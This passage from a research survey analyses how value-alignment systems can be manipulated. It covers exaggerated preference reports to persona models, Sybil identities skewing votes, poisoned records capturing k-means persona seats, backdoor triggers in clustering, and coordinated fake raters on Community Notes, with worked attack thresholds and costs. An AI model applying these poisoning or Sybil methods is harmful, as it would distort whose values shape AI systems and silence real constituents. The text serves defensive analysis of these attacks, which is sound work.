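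*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits, rather than eliminates, what people can gain from misreporting. It assumes that each group wants the model to give the group's favourite answer as often as possible. Under this assumption, a group does best to name its true favourite, but may still gain from misreporting the rest of its ranking.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result about ordinary RLHF. It assumes, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, that people value answers by adding up weighted features. It considers a model that repeatedly chooses between two answers and is trained on everyone's pooled labels, with no record of who gave which. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and training covers the same questions as later use, this model affects people's welfare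 as if it picked a labeller at random for each question and copied their choice. That is strategyproof, because each label is only a vote for one answer, so labellers can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

The finding is compatible with the Borda result because they concern different uses of the labels. A model that always gives the highest-scoring of many answers chooses a single winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The model that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe varies its answers, which makes it closer to a lottery. Their result holds exactly only for perfectly consistent labellers. A labeller whose honest choices would sometimes vary could gain influence by always choosing the same side.

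Random dictatorship can still perform arbitrarily badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the worst case occurs when a small group very strongly prefers one outcome and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. On four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the achievable welfare. These datasets lacked that extreme pattern, but a survey about the rights of a small minority might well have it.

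### When personas drift towards the model's default

Conitzer and colleagues propose a training method that resembles a persona system. A model predicts how a person with given features would rate each answer, and the system combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample. The designers can combine them with a median, which resists exaggeration if the predictions are accurate. Predictions that lean towards the model's expectations could bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

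Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, provide a way to analyse this. Two people, Alice and Bob, each have an AI agent to represent them. A person's preference is a single number, θ, and the model starts with a prior, μ, which is its guess about people in general. Each person chooses how much information to reveal, α, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The preference that the agent expresses is, on average,

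λ(α) × θ + (1 − λ(α)) × μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The joint decision is the average of what the two agents express. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference, but revealing information takes effort, and the cost of revealing everything is infinite. As a result, nobody reveals everything, and every agent whose person differs from the prior leans towards it.

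Chen and colleagues found that people on opposite sides of the prior reveal more of their information than people on the same side. Suppose Alice and Bob each differ from the prior by 3. Under the cost and learning functions in the simulations, each reveals 89% of their information if they are on opposite sides, because each has to counter the other's influence. The decision is then the same compromise they would have reached in person. If they are on the same side, each relies partly on the other and reveals only 67%, so the decision differs from the prior by 2, although both want 3.

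In this model, people can withhold information but cannot lie. But if an agent treated false information like true information, its drift towards the prior would seem to reward exaggeration. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding by Chen and colleagues.

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 10, the prior is 5 and λ is 0.6. A constituent whose real view is 8 gets a persona that expresses 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. If the constituent claims a view of 10, the persona expresses 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, which is exactly what they believe. In general, the claim that produces an accurate persona is

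μ + (θ − μ)/λ

so the weaker the influence of the profile, the more a person has to exaggerate. At λ = 0.5, someone with a view of 8 would have to claim 11, which is off the scale. An honest way to reduce the drift is to reveal more, but this takes time and gives up privacy, whereas ticking a more extreme box is free.

A median would not remove this incentive. Suppose three constituents hold views of 2, 8 and 9. With the same prior and λ, their personas express 3.2, 6.8 and 7.4, so the median is 6.8. If the person with a view of 8 claims 10, their persona expresses 8 and the median rises to 7.4, which is closer to what they want. The median is strategyproof when people set their own numbers, but here the model changes the numbers before the system combines them.

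In the South Korean nuclear-reactor study, agents that received their respondent's answer mostly took that side, so λ is probably close to 1 for questions that a profile answers directly. The drift is likely to be stronger on questions that the profile doesn't cover. Real persona errors are also less regular than the formula implies, and the Korean policy personas often got the direction of group differences wrong. A constituent who exaggerated without knowing the model's errors could therefore get a less accurate persona than if they had answered honestly.

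A designer who knew λ and μ could reverse the drift and remove this reason to exaggerate, but would have to estimate both for each kind of question. Discounting extreme answers would be simpler, but it could make matters worse. People whose views differ most from the model's prior have the most to gain from exaggerating, and in the survey data, someone who exaggerates from 8 to 10 looks the same as someone who really believes 10.

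## One actor behind many constituents

When each constituent has one vote, taking the median vote gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, but it offers much less protection against someone who votes many times under different names.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft Research described it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which concerns networks where strangers' computers store files and run calculations for one another. Such a network might keep a file on five computers in case one fails or is controlled by an attacker. If all five are one computer using different names, the copies offer no protection. Value surveys also depend on separate identities, because 1,000 answers are better evidence of public opinion than one only if they come from different people.

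A Sybil identity is one of several identities that a single actor runs and the system counts as separate people. Under the formal definition in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a real constituent's own identity becomes a Sybil identity once they add a second one.

Douceur asked how a system could tell identities apart without a trusted authority to certify them. The system could set each identity a puzzle that uses up most of a computer's capacity, but an attacker with 20 times the resources of the weakest honest participant could still pass as 20 participants. If the system tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and create as many identities as they like. The system could also accept newcomers whom a certain number of members vouch for, but an attacker who controls that many members can have them vouch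 for any number of fakes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

A questionnaire also tests resources, because answering it takes time. But one person can answer an online survey repeatedly if it stays open for two weeks, and a program can fill in many copies at once. A citizens' assembly that meets in one room comes closer to passing Douceur's test, because one person can't occupy two seats at the same time.

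Extra identities also reduce the share of bad actors a system can tolerate. If it can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad actor runs *g* of them, then bad actors can make up only about φ/*g* of participants. For example, a survey that can tolerate 10% false records can tolerate only about 0.5% of its participants each submitting 20 false records.

### How extra identities move a median

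Suppose again that 40 of 100 people want a 3 and 60 want a 6, so the median is 6. If one of the 40 adds 21 identities that all report 3, there are 61 votes for 3 and 60 for 6, and the median falls to 3. This person gives their real opinion in all 22 votes, so a check for exaggerated or inconsistent answers would find nothing wrong.

If opinions are more spread out, the median moves gradually. Adding *m* fake identities at the low end of a pool of *n* real people moves the median from the 50th percentile of the real people's opinions to roughly the (50 − 50*m*/*n*)th. With 100 fake identities and 1,000 real people, that is the 45th percentile.

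Random dictatorship is also safe against lies but vulnerable to extra identities. The person with 22 of the 121 identities has an 18% chance of being drawn, up from 1% with one identity. Majority voting between two options has the same weakness, as Wagman and Conitzer point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008).

### Rules that ignore extra votes

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from casting additional votes under other names. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, combine this with a second condition, participation, which means that nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. A short argument shows how much the two conditions rule out:

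1. Suppose a voter adds an exact copy of their own vote. Because the rule is false-name-proof, the result can't get better for them.
2. Treat the copy as a new voter. Because of participation, the result can't get worse for that voter.
3. The original and the copy rank the options identically, so the result must stay the same.

The rule's result can therefore depend on which opinions are present, but not on how many people hold each one. The result must be the same whether 999 people vote for A and one for B, or one votes for A and 999 for B. Unless the rule uses chance, it must pick the same option whenever people disagree. If that option is A, a single vote for A is enough to adopt it and block B.

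The same pattern appears when people choose any number of items from a list, such as principles for an AI constitution. Fioravanti and Jordi Massó proved in 2024 that if a rule is strategyproof and false-name-proof and allows every possible set of items to win, each item needs either just one vote or everyone's vote to be chosen. The result assumes separable preferences, meaning that whether someone wants an item doesn't depend on which others are chosen. Someone who accepts monitoring only with an independent regulator doesn't fit this assumption. Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider rules that use only each voter's favourite set, treat all items alike and allow every set to win. They show that if voters may have any preferences over sets, no such rule satisfies both false-name-proofness and participation.

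A second identity adds nothing under these rules because the first already has all the power. A single fabricated respondent could put a harmful principle into the constitution under the one-vote rule, or keep out any principle under the unanimity rule.

Adding randomness makes the rules fairer between options but hardly more useful. With two options, the best neutral rule picks a unanimous favourite if there is one and otherwise tosses a coin. Wagman and Conitzer note that it does so even when the vote is 100 to 1.

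### Charging for identities

Those results assume that an extra identity costs nothing. Wagman and Conitzer instead suppose that everyone's first vote is free and each further vote costs *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Unless the vote is unanimous, their rule gives the leading option a probability of winning of

½ + *c* × (its lead in votes)

up to a maximum of 1. If *c* is 0.01, an option that leads by 10 votes wins 60% of the time, and one that leads by 50 always wins. An extra vote raises an option's chance by at most one percentage point, and costs as much as that point is worth, so nobody gains by buying one. In large groups, leads of under 50 votes become rare, and the rule almost always picks the option that most people want.

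The guarantee fails if people share the cost. In a 2–2 tie with *c* at 0.15, if both supporters of A add a vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such coalitions, but with *c* at 0.1 and support for A anywhere between one third and two thirds, it picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large groups.

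High stakes are another problem for a system that sets AI policy. The survey agent that evaded every test in the study by Zhang and colleagues cost $6.23 per survey. If a policy is worth $100,000 to a company, *c* is about 0.00006, and an option that wins by 999 votes to 1 would have only a 56% chance of being adopted. The organisers would have to set the rule for whichever participant has the most to gain, and they are unlikely to know who that is.

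A small cost per identity doesn't protect random dictatorship either. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) analyses a prize that people win with probability proportional to their number of identities. If the prize is worth 10, each identity costs 0.1 and other people have three identities in total, one identity brings an expected profit of 2.4 and two bring 3.8. By the same formula, the best choice is 14 identities, for an expected profit of about 6.8.

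### Identities on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives an idea of how many identities people create when new ones are almost free. The security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and described its contents in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026). The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple program could have created millions.

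A few owners could account for most of the agents, so an average of 88 doesn't mean that a typical owner had that many. Many of the agents also seem to have been inactive. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site's first two months, found only 175,036 different agents.

*Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that Moltbook had no bot farms. It examined 106,916 X (formerly Twitter) accounts linked to agents and found that 99.99% of them controlled exactly one agent. This is weak evidence that each account belonged to a different person, because one person can open several X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography.

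A few accounts can also dominate a site just by posting a lot. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments over two weeks, often posting within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened, which suggests that crude Sybil attacks are easy to stop once someone looks for them.

Moltbook did not promise one agent per person, so owning several agents was not fraud. The case shows that the number of identities is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. It also shows how quickly the effort needed to create an identity can fall. Wagman and Conitzer's example of such effort was solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Agents on Moltbook have to solve one before posting, and according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a language model can do it for them.

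### Voting anchored on the status quo

A system that can't keep Sybil identities out can still make changes harder to pass. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier work by Gal Shahaf and others that treats the status quo as a special option. A rule is safe if Sybil identities can't change the status quo against the wishes of the honest majority. It is live if honest voters who all agree can still change the status quo, whatever the Sybil identities do.

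Let σ be the share of voters who are fake or duplicate, and suppose that every honest person votes. The rule adds virtual votes for the status quo, equal to σ times the number of voters. A proposal then passes only if it gets more than

½ + σ/2

of the real votes. Even if every Sybil identity supports the proposal, more than ½ − σ/2 of the votes must come from honest people. That is over half of the honest share, 1 − σ, so the rule is safe.

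Suppose a pool has 1,000 personas, of which 200 are Sybils and 800 represent real constituents. Under simple majority rule, the attacker needs the support of 301 of the 800 constituents to pass a proposal. If the rule adds 200 virtual votes for the status quo, a proposal needs 601 votes, so at least 401 constituents must support it along with the attacker's 200 Sybils. But if the attacker opposes the proposal, 601 of the 800 constituents must support it, or just over 75%.

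| Sybil share | Share of votes a proposal must exceed | Share of honest voters it must exceed if all Sybil identities oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33⅓% | 66⅔% | 100% |

When Sybils make up one third of the voters, even unanimous honest voters can't change anything. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better and still be safe. In a panel of ten personas, the rule can withstand at most three Sybils, and a proposal then needs the votes of all seven honest personas. If a survey counted each of Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents as a person, but each owner was entitled to only one identity, the Sybil share would be nearly 99%.

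Low turnout makes the limit stricter. If μ is the share of all voters who are honest but don't vote, a rule can be both safe and live only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 10% Sybil identities, no rule can be both once abstention reaches 35%, and if half of the voters abstain, no rule can be both even without Sybil identities. This condition assumes the worst about the people who abstain. If those who vote are a random sample of honest people, the condition in a large population is 3σ + μ < 1, which means that Sybil identities must cast less than a third of the votes. A persona pool therefore keeps the one-third limit if it is built from a random sample, but may not if it is built from volunteers.

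The theory assumes that honest votes are fixed, so it poorly fits systems whose agents debate before voting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Cui and Du in which a minority of controlled agents argued confidently and drew the others towards the attacker's position. Sybil identities that persuade honest personas gain votes that σ doesn't include.

### The status quo for a new AI system

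Virtual votes can also protect a median. In the example with 21 added identities, suppose the status quo is 6. Adding 21 virtual votes for 6 gives 81 votes for 6 and 61 for 3, so the median stays at 6, as most honest voters want. If the status quo is 3, the virtual votes help the attacker instead. The count becomes 82 votes for 3 and 60 for 6, so the median stays at 3 although most honest voters want 6. The rule still counts as safe, because safety only means that the result lies between the status quo and the honest outcome.

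The choice of status quo therefore matters a great deal, and when an AI system's values are first being set, the right choice is not obvious. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) discuss a similar case in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, that of a country writing its first constitution. They argue that voters must be able to choose no constitution, in which case the drafters have to come back with a better proposal.

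A language model without a constitution still has tendencies from its training, so leaving it alone is not neutral. The developer could instead treat its own draft, or the values of its previous model, as the status quo. If the Sybil identities in the pool of 1,000 opposed a rival proposal that 70% of the honest constituents support, the proposal would get 560 votes and fail, and the developer's text would stand. The developer would probably also estimate σ, and a higher estimate makes its text harder to replace.

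Another possible status quo is not releasing the system. This gives the developer a reason to propose values that most people accept, but it also lets a competitor with 200 Sybil identities block a release that 70% of constituents want. For a system like SAGE, which consults personas about individual questions, the natural status quo is the reply the model would give without consulting them. An attacker who likes that reply would only have to prevent agreement on any other.

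### Copied voters and copied options

An attacker can also copy the options without changing the voters. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies this in RLHF, which gives each answer a score, or reward. The standard method in effect uses the Borda count, so an answer's rank depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

The proof uses three answers, A, B and C, and a population in which 45% prefer A to C and 64% prefer B to C. Each answer's score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each answer, counting a comparison with itself as 0.5. A comes first with 1.59, ahead of B with 1.50. Adding an exact copy of C gives A another 0.45 and B another 0.64, so B now leads by 2.14 to 2.04, although no voters have joined or changed their minds.

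Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving similar answers less weight. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers and weight it by the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. In one of their examples, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth answer close to one of the answers weighted 0.375, that pair has a combined weight of 0.42. The weights of the other two answers fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

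The weighted method is provably robust to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing answer's reward by more than δ. The guarantee doesn't give a single value of ε that works for every dataset, so an auditor can't use it to determine how similar two answers must be in practice. It also assumes that people value similar answers similarly, and that the data reflect the population's true preferences between every pair of answers.

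The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play the people judging them, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward before the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, and art had the highest afterward. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-copies. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, so it provides little evidence of how often near-copies distort real training data.

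The weighting does not protect against copied voters. If 200 Sybil identities prefer B to A, the recorded preference between the two is wrong however the system weights the answers. A system cannot simply apply the same correction to people, because two people with identical views are still two constituents, even though two nearly identical answers add little information about what people want. A rule that ignored every copied vote would count 999 supporters the same as one, so weights that discount near-duplicate records can only be a partial solution. On Remesh, where participants write the options themselves, one person with many identities could copy both the voters and the options.

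## How poisoned records change the personas that clustering selects

Extra records count for less when a system groups similar records and gives each group one representative. A thousand copies of one record fall into the same group, so they get only one representative. But a few poisoned records in the right place can still take a representative away from real constituents.

This kind of sorting, called clustering, lets designers reduce thousands of records to a few personas. A discussion among thousands of agents would be slow and expensive, and its transcript would be too long to read. Picking a few personas at random avoids these problems but can leave out minority views. Five random draws miss a view held by 10% of the pool 59% of the time. Clustering reserves places for different opinions, much as quotas can for different ages or regions.

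### How k-means and k-medoids choose

Both methods treat each record as a point whose coordinates are its answers, so that people who answer alike are close together. The designer chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The k-means algorithm then works as follows:

1. It picks *k* records at random as starting centres.
2. It assigns every record to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of the records assigned to it.
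4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no record changes cluster.

The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between records and their centres. A single run can end with a poor arrangement, so designers usually run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest total.

A k-means centre is an average and may not match anybody's answers. In k-medoids, each centre must be a real record, called a medoid. A common version starts with *k* records as medoids, assigns every other record to the nearest one, and swaps a medoid for another record whenever that reduces the total distance between records and their medoids. These distances are usually not squared.

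Flechtner used k-means in an August 2026 study of deliberation between language models. Members of three citizens' assemblies had rated a list of statements before their discussions. Flechtner converted each rating into standard deviations from the average for that statement, treated missing answers as average, and sorted the members into five clusters, using 30 random starts. For each cluster, a language model received the five statements on which the cluster differed most from the whole assembly and wrote a profile of someone with those views. A second model had to recover at least three of the five statements from the profile alone. Each discussion between models had five agents, one for each cluster.

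| Topic | Participants | Cluster sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in Australia | 29 | 1, 2, 2, 10, 14 |
| Fremantle bridge | 41 | 7, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Swiss healthcare | 56 | 1, 11, 11, 12, 21 |

On energy, five of the 29 participants supplied three of the five personas. On healthcare, one person got as much representation as a group of 21 others. Flechtner wanted a diverse discussion rather than a proportional one, and the small pilot of 60 discussions didn't set any policy. Still, it shows that unusual records can get their own persona even when nobody is trying to manipulate the selection. The second model's check would not stop someone from forging records, because it tests whether a profile matches its cluster, not whether the people in the cluster are real.

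Converting ratings to standard deviations also helps an outlier stand apart. If 55 of 56 people give a statement the same rating and one person differs, that person's rating is √55, or about 7.4, standard deviations from the average, however slight the disagreement. A forger who wants a separate cluster should therefore differ on the statements that everyone else rates the same.

### How fifteen records capture a seat

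An attacker can create a cluster by placing records together, far from everyone else's. Since the number of clusters, *k*, is fixed, the new cluster may force two real ones to merge. If the poisoned records are too few to form a cluster, they can still move the centre of the one they join. The attacker can also place records between two groups, so that an algorithm that links neighbouring records treats both as one.

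Suppose a pool contains three groups, A, B and C, of 100 identical records each. A and B are 2 units apart, and C is much further away. The system uses k-means with *k* = 3, so each group gets a persona. An attacker then adds a clump of *m* identical records 4 units from C, the group nearest to it.

There are now four groups for three centres, so two groups have to share. Combining groups of *a* and *b* records that are a distance *d* apart adds this much to the total squared distance:

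*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *d*²

Leaving the clump with C therefore adds 1600*m* / (100 + *m*) to the total squared distance, while merging A and B adds 200. With 14 poisoned records, the first option adds 196.5, which is still less. With 15, it adds 208.7, so the best arrangement gives the clump its own centre and merges A and B.

At that point, 4.8% of the records account for a third of the seats, while A and B share one seat despite making up 63% of the pool. Suppose A and B support a policy that C opposes. The three honest personas would approve it two to one. After the attack, the clump's persona and C's can vote it down, even though 200 of the 300 real constituents support it. An auditor who checked A's records to learn why A's persona had disappeared would find nothing wrong, because the poisoned records are far from A's.

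If each real group has *n* records, the two closest groups are *d* apart and the clump is *D* from its nearest group, the attacker needs

*m* > *n* × *d*² / (2*D*² − *d*²)

Four records are enough at 8 units from C, and one is enough beyond about 14.2 units. Survey answers have a limited range, so a record can only be so far away. But real groups often overlap, so merging them takes few records.

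Running k-means from many random starts makes the capture more likely. Each start has about a 6% chance of putting one centre in the clump, one in C and one in A or B, which leads directly to the captured arrangement. With 30 starts, the chance that at least one does this is 83%, and the algorithm keeps that result because it has the lowest total squared distance.

Fourteen poisoned records, just below the threshold, still move C's centre by about half a unit, so its persona shifts towards the attacker's views.

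Weighting each persona's vote by the size of its cluster would reduce the clump to 4.8% of the votes and save the policy. But A and B would still share a persona with views halfway between theirs, and it would cast all 200 votes the same way even on a question that divides them. In a discussion, the clump's agent would also get as many turns as each of the others. A minimum cluster size could exclude the clump, but it would also exclude small groups of real constituents. The selection rule that Kraiczy and colleagues use for SAGE requires *n*/*k* votes for a place, or 105 in this pool, so the 15 records would need 90 others near them to get one.

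The clump affects k-medoids less because the method doesn't square the distances. Leaving the clump with C adds 4*m* to the total distance, and merging A and B adds 200, as before, so the attacker needs 51 records, or 14.5% of the pool. Up to that point, C's persona doesn't move.

However, k-medoids is vulnerable to a single record placed inside a group. The medoid is the record with the smallest total distance to the rest of its cluster. In a real group, where answers vary, an attacker who can see them can calculate the point that minimises this total and put a forged record there, or close enough to be more central than any real record. That forged record could then represent 100 people. Its answers to the clustering questions would look moderate, but its narrative text and its answers to any other questions could contain whatever the attacker wanted.

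### Experiments on attacking clusters

Security researchers have studied attacks on clustering since at least 2008, mainly because companies use clustering to sort malicious software. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes poisoning, which spoils the grouping of other records, from obfuscation, which hides the attacker's records inside an existing cluster. The paper tests both on single-linkage clustering, which starts with each record in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. An attacker can therefore merge two groups by adding a few records between them.

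One experiment used 990 images of handwritten zeros, ones and sixes. Adding about two attack images, or 0.2% of the data, split the three original clusters into 100, the most the setup allowed. In another experiment, with 475 samples of malicious software, adding 5% attack samples raised the number of clusters from about nine to between 20 and 25. The researchers let the algorithm choose the number of clusters that best preserved the original grouping, so a real system might do worse.

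Points placed at random had no effect in either experiment, because the algorithm put each one in a cluster of its own. Biggio and colleagues count this as a failed attack, but it would succeed in a system that gives every cluster a persona, because each added point would then get its own persona.

The obfuscation test made 100 images of threes gradually more like sixes, to move them into the cluster of sixes. Moderate changes worked, but larger ones separated some of the threes again. The partly altered images had connected the rest to the sixes, and the larger changes removed that connection.

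These attackers knew all the data and exactly how the algorithm worked. Biggio and colleagues thought that k-means might resist poisoning better because it relies on averages, but they didn't test this. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) later proved that k-means has a related weakness: changing one record near the boundary between two clusters can cause other, unaltered records to switch clusters.

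An attacker doesn't have to know which algorithm the system uses. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) describes an attacker who can see the records, alter some of them and get the resulting clusters from the system. The attack program starts with a random set of small changes, then repeatedly combines and varies earlier attempts, favouring those that disrupt the clusters most while altering little. It significantly disrupted several clustering methods on three datasets. A data supplier or insider could do this by testing edits on a private copy of the pool.

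Clusters can also withstand changes up to a point and then shift suddenly, as they do in the worked example. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (2025) tested convex clustering, a different method, on 100 flower measurements, adding the same amount to five of them. No flowers switched clusters until the addition reached 4.3 units, when six switched at once. A designer who finds that small edits to a persona pool have no effect can't assume that slightly larger ones are safe.

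Some systems cluster the output of a neural network instead of the answers themselves, so attackers can also target the network. The attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) trains the network to group images that contain a hidden trigger with unrelated ones. Ordinary images still cluster normally, so tests on clean data may not reveal the problem. In a persona pool, the trigger might be an innocuous phrase in a profile, though nobody seems to have tried this. Attackers can also exploit demographic labels. Clustering algorithms that try to treat protected groups fairly need group labels as input, and *Robust Fair Clustering* (2022) attacks them through those labels.

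The review *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) found that most attacks on clustering depend on knowing the data. Keeping a survey private therefore gives some protection against outsiders, particularly against attempts to merge two specific groups or take over a medoid. Forming a distant clump of poisoned records takes much less knowledge, since the attacker only needs to guess which answers almost nobody gives.

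### Community Notes and feigned agreement

These experiments used images, software and measurements, not constituents' opinions. The closest system in public use is Community Notes, which adds short corrections to misleading posts on X. Contributors rate proposed notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

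To judge this, an algorithm places raters and notes on a line that mostly corresponds to political orientation. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain, it models each rating as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

where μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and *i*ₙ stays low. A note generally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40.

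Having few ratings also keeps a note's *i*ₙ low. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with ten ratings therefore needs an average of about 0.76, adjusted for the raters' generosity and positions, to be published, and one with 50 needs about 0.47.

Community Notes selects notes using ratings from many people, rather than dividing people into clusters and choosing representatives. A tight clump of accounts, which works against k-means, gains little here because the algorithm attributes its support to a shared point of view. Attackers instead have to spread their accounts out so that they look like people who disagree.

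Selvam and colleagues simulated such an attack in two stages. In the first, each of 100 fake accounts rated 100 existing notes as a person at a chosen point on the line would. A small model predicted the notes' positions from their text, and the accounts ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4. In the second, accounts at different positions supported the same note, which the algorithm counts as agreement across the divide.

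Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. That figure assumes accounts can fall anywhere from −1 to 1, and it drops to 7.0% with the range that the fake accounts actually reached. No note that already scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

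The researchers estimate a cost of $30.50 per note, based on $3 phone plans for ten accounts and five cents per rating. This excludes the first stage. At the same rate, 100 preparatory ratings from each account would add $50, although the attacker could reuse the accounts.

A "not helpful" rating sometimes raises a note's score. The algorithm in effect fits a line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' positions, and takes the line's height at zero as the score. If everyone near −0.5 likes a note, a low rating from someone at −1 makes the line slope upwards towards the centre, which raises its height at zero.

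Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI. The study covers only the core of the algorithm, and X has other safeguards. For example, it searches for accounts that rate the same notes together and recalculates without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but the fake accounts are deliberately on both sides.

After the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose to be in that sample. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, costing about $3,000 per note. A persona system could similarly cluster a randomly recruited part of its pool separately and check whether the same viewpoints appear.

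### Suppressing notes and weighting raters

Attackers can also use ratings to keep accurate notes from appearing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, no helpful note was published. A filter is supposed to remove raters who often disagree with the final decisions, but this many bad raters changed the decisions themselves, so the filter no longer removed them.

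When bad raters made up about 20% of all raters and targeted only notes that leaned one way, they could suppress all of those notes and leave the rest unaffected. Polarisation among honest raters and a preference for rating notes from one side made this easier. Depending on these conditions, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

These shares apply to the whole population of raters, while the attack by Selvam and colleagues needs only a few ratings on one note. The simulation also assumes that bad raters always recognise a helpful note. Even without bad raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes. Truong and colleagues point out that targeted suppression can be detected, because the share of targeted notes that the algorithm publishes drops from about 20% to 1%. Detecting it requires a reliable way to tell which side a note is on, and the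 algorithm's own estimates of this can be poor.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes already published. The note must still qualify after one more opposing rating of maximum weight. This gives a small margin against suppression, but feigned support from both sides would still count in a note's favour.

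Another defence gives raters unequal influence. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) give each rater a weight, which multiplies the note's quality in the formula. The weight starts at 1, rises if the person's ratings follow the notes' estimated quality after allowing for ideology, and falls if they don't. In April 2026 they tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. When they replaced some raters' votes with partisan, random or always-favourable ones, those raters' average weight dropped to between 0.48 and 0.62.

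They then simulated 100 groups that each gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The new method reduced the average squared shift in those notes' scores by 8% with 10 raters per group, 39% with 40 and 31% with 80, so most of the damage remained. Each attacker's influence came from a record of at least 50 real ratings, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate honestly to gain influence and then use it on a few targets.

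This defence would be hard to apply to personas. Goyal and colleagues justify unequal influence by treating Community Notes as a way to pool information, not as a vote, so a rater who keeps failing to recognise good notes deserves less say. But constituents whose values differ from the consensus haven't made a mistake, and reducing their influence would weaken the minority views that clustering is supposed to preserve.

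## Limits on how far poisoned personas can move the result

A robustness bound is a proved limit on how far an attacker who controls at most *m* records can move the result, whatever those records contain. Unlike an experiment, which shows only that certain attacks failed, a bound also covers untested attacks and attackers who know exactly how the system works. But it applies only to the quantity it was proved for, which may not be the one that matters in a persona system.

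A plain average has a simple bound. Suppose *n* honest records and *m* poisoned ones each give an answer between 0 and 1. The poisoned records can move the average by at most

*m* / (*n* + *m*)

With 300 honest records and 15 poisoned ones, the attacker can move the result by at most 0.048, or just under five percentage points. The attacker reaches this maximum only if every honest answer is at one end of the scale and every poisoned answer is at the other.

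### Equal seats and weighted seats

This bound does not hold if the system replaces the records with a few representatives. If *k* representatives count equally, changing the answer of one can move the average by up to 1/*k*, which is 0.33 with three seats and 0.1 with ten. The average can move further if poisoned records take a seat and force two real groups to share another, as when 15 poisoned records took one of the three seats held by groups A, B and C. The merged persona may answer differently from both personas it replaces, so two seats can change and the limit is 2/*k*.

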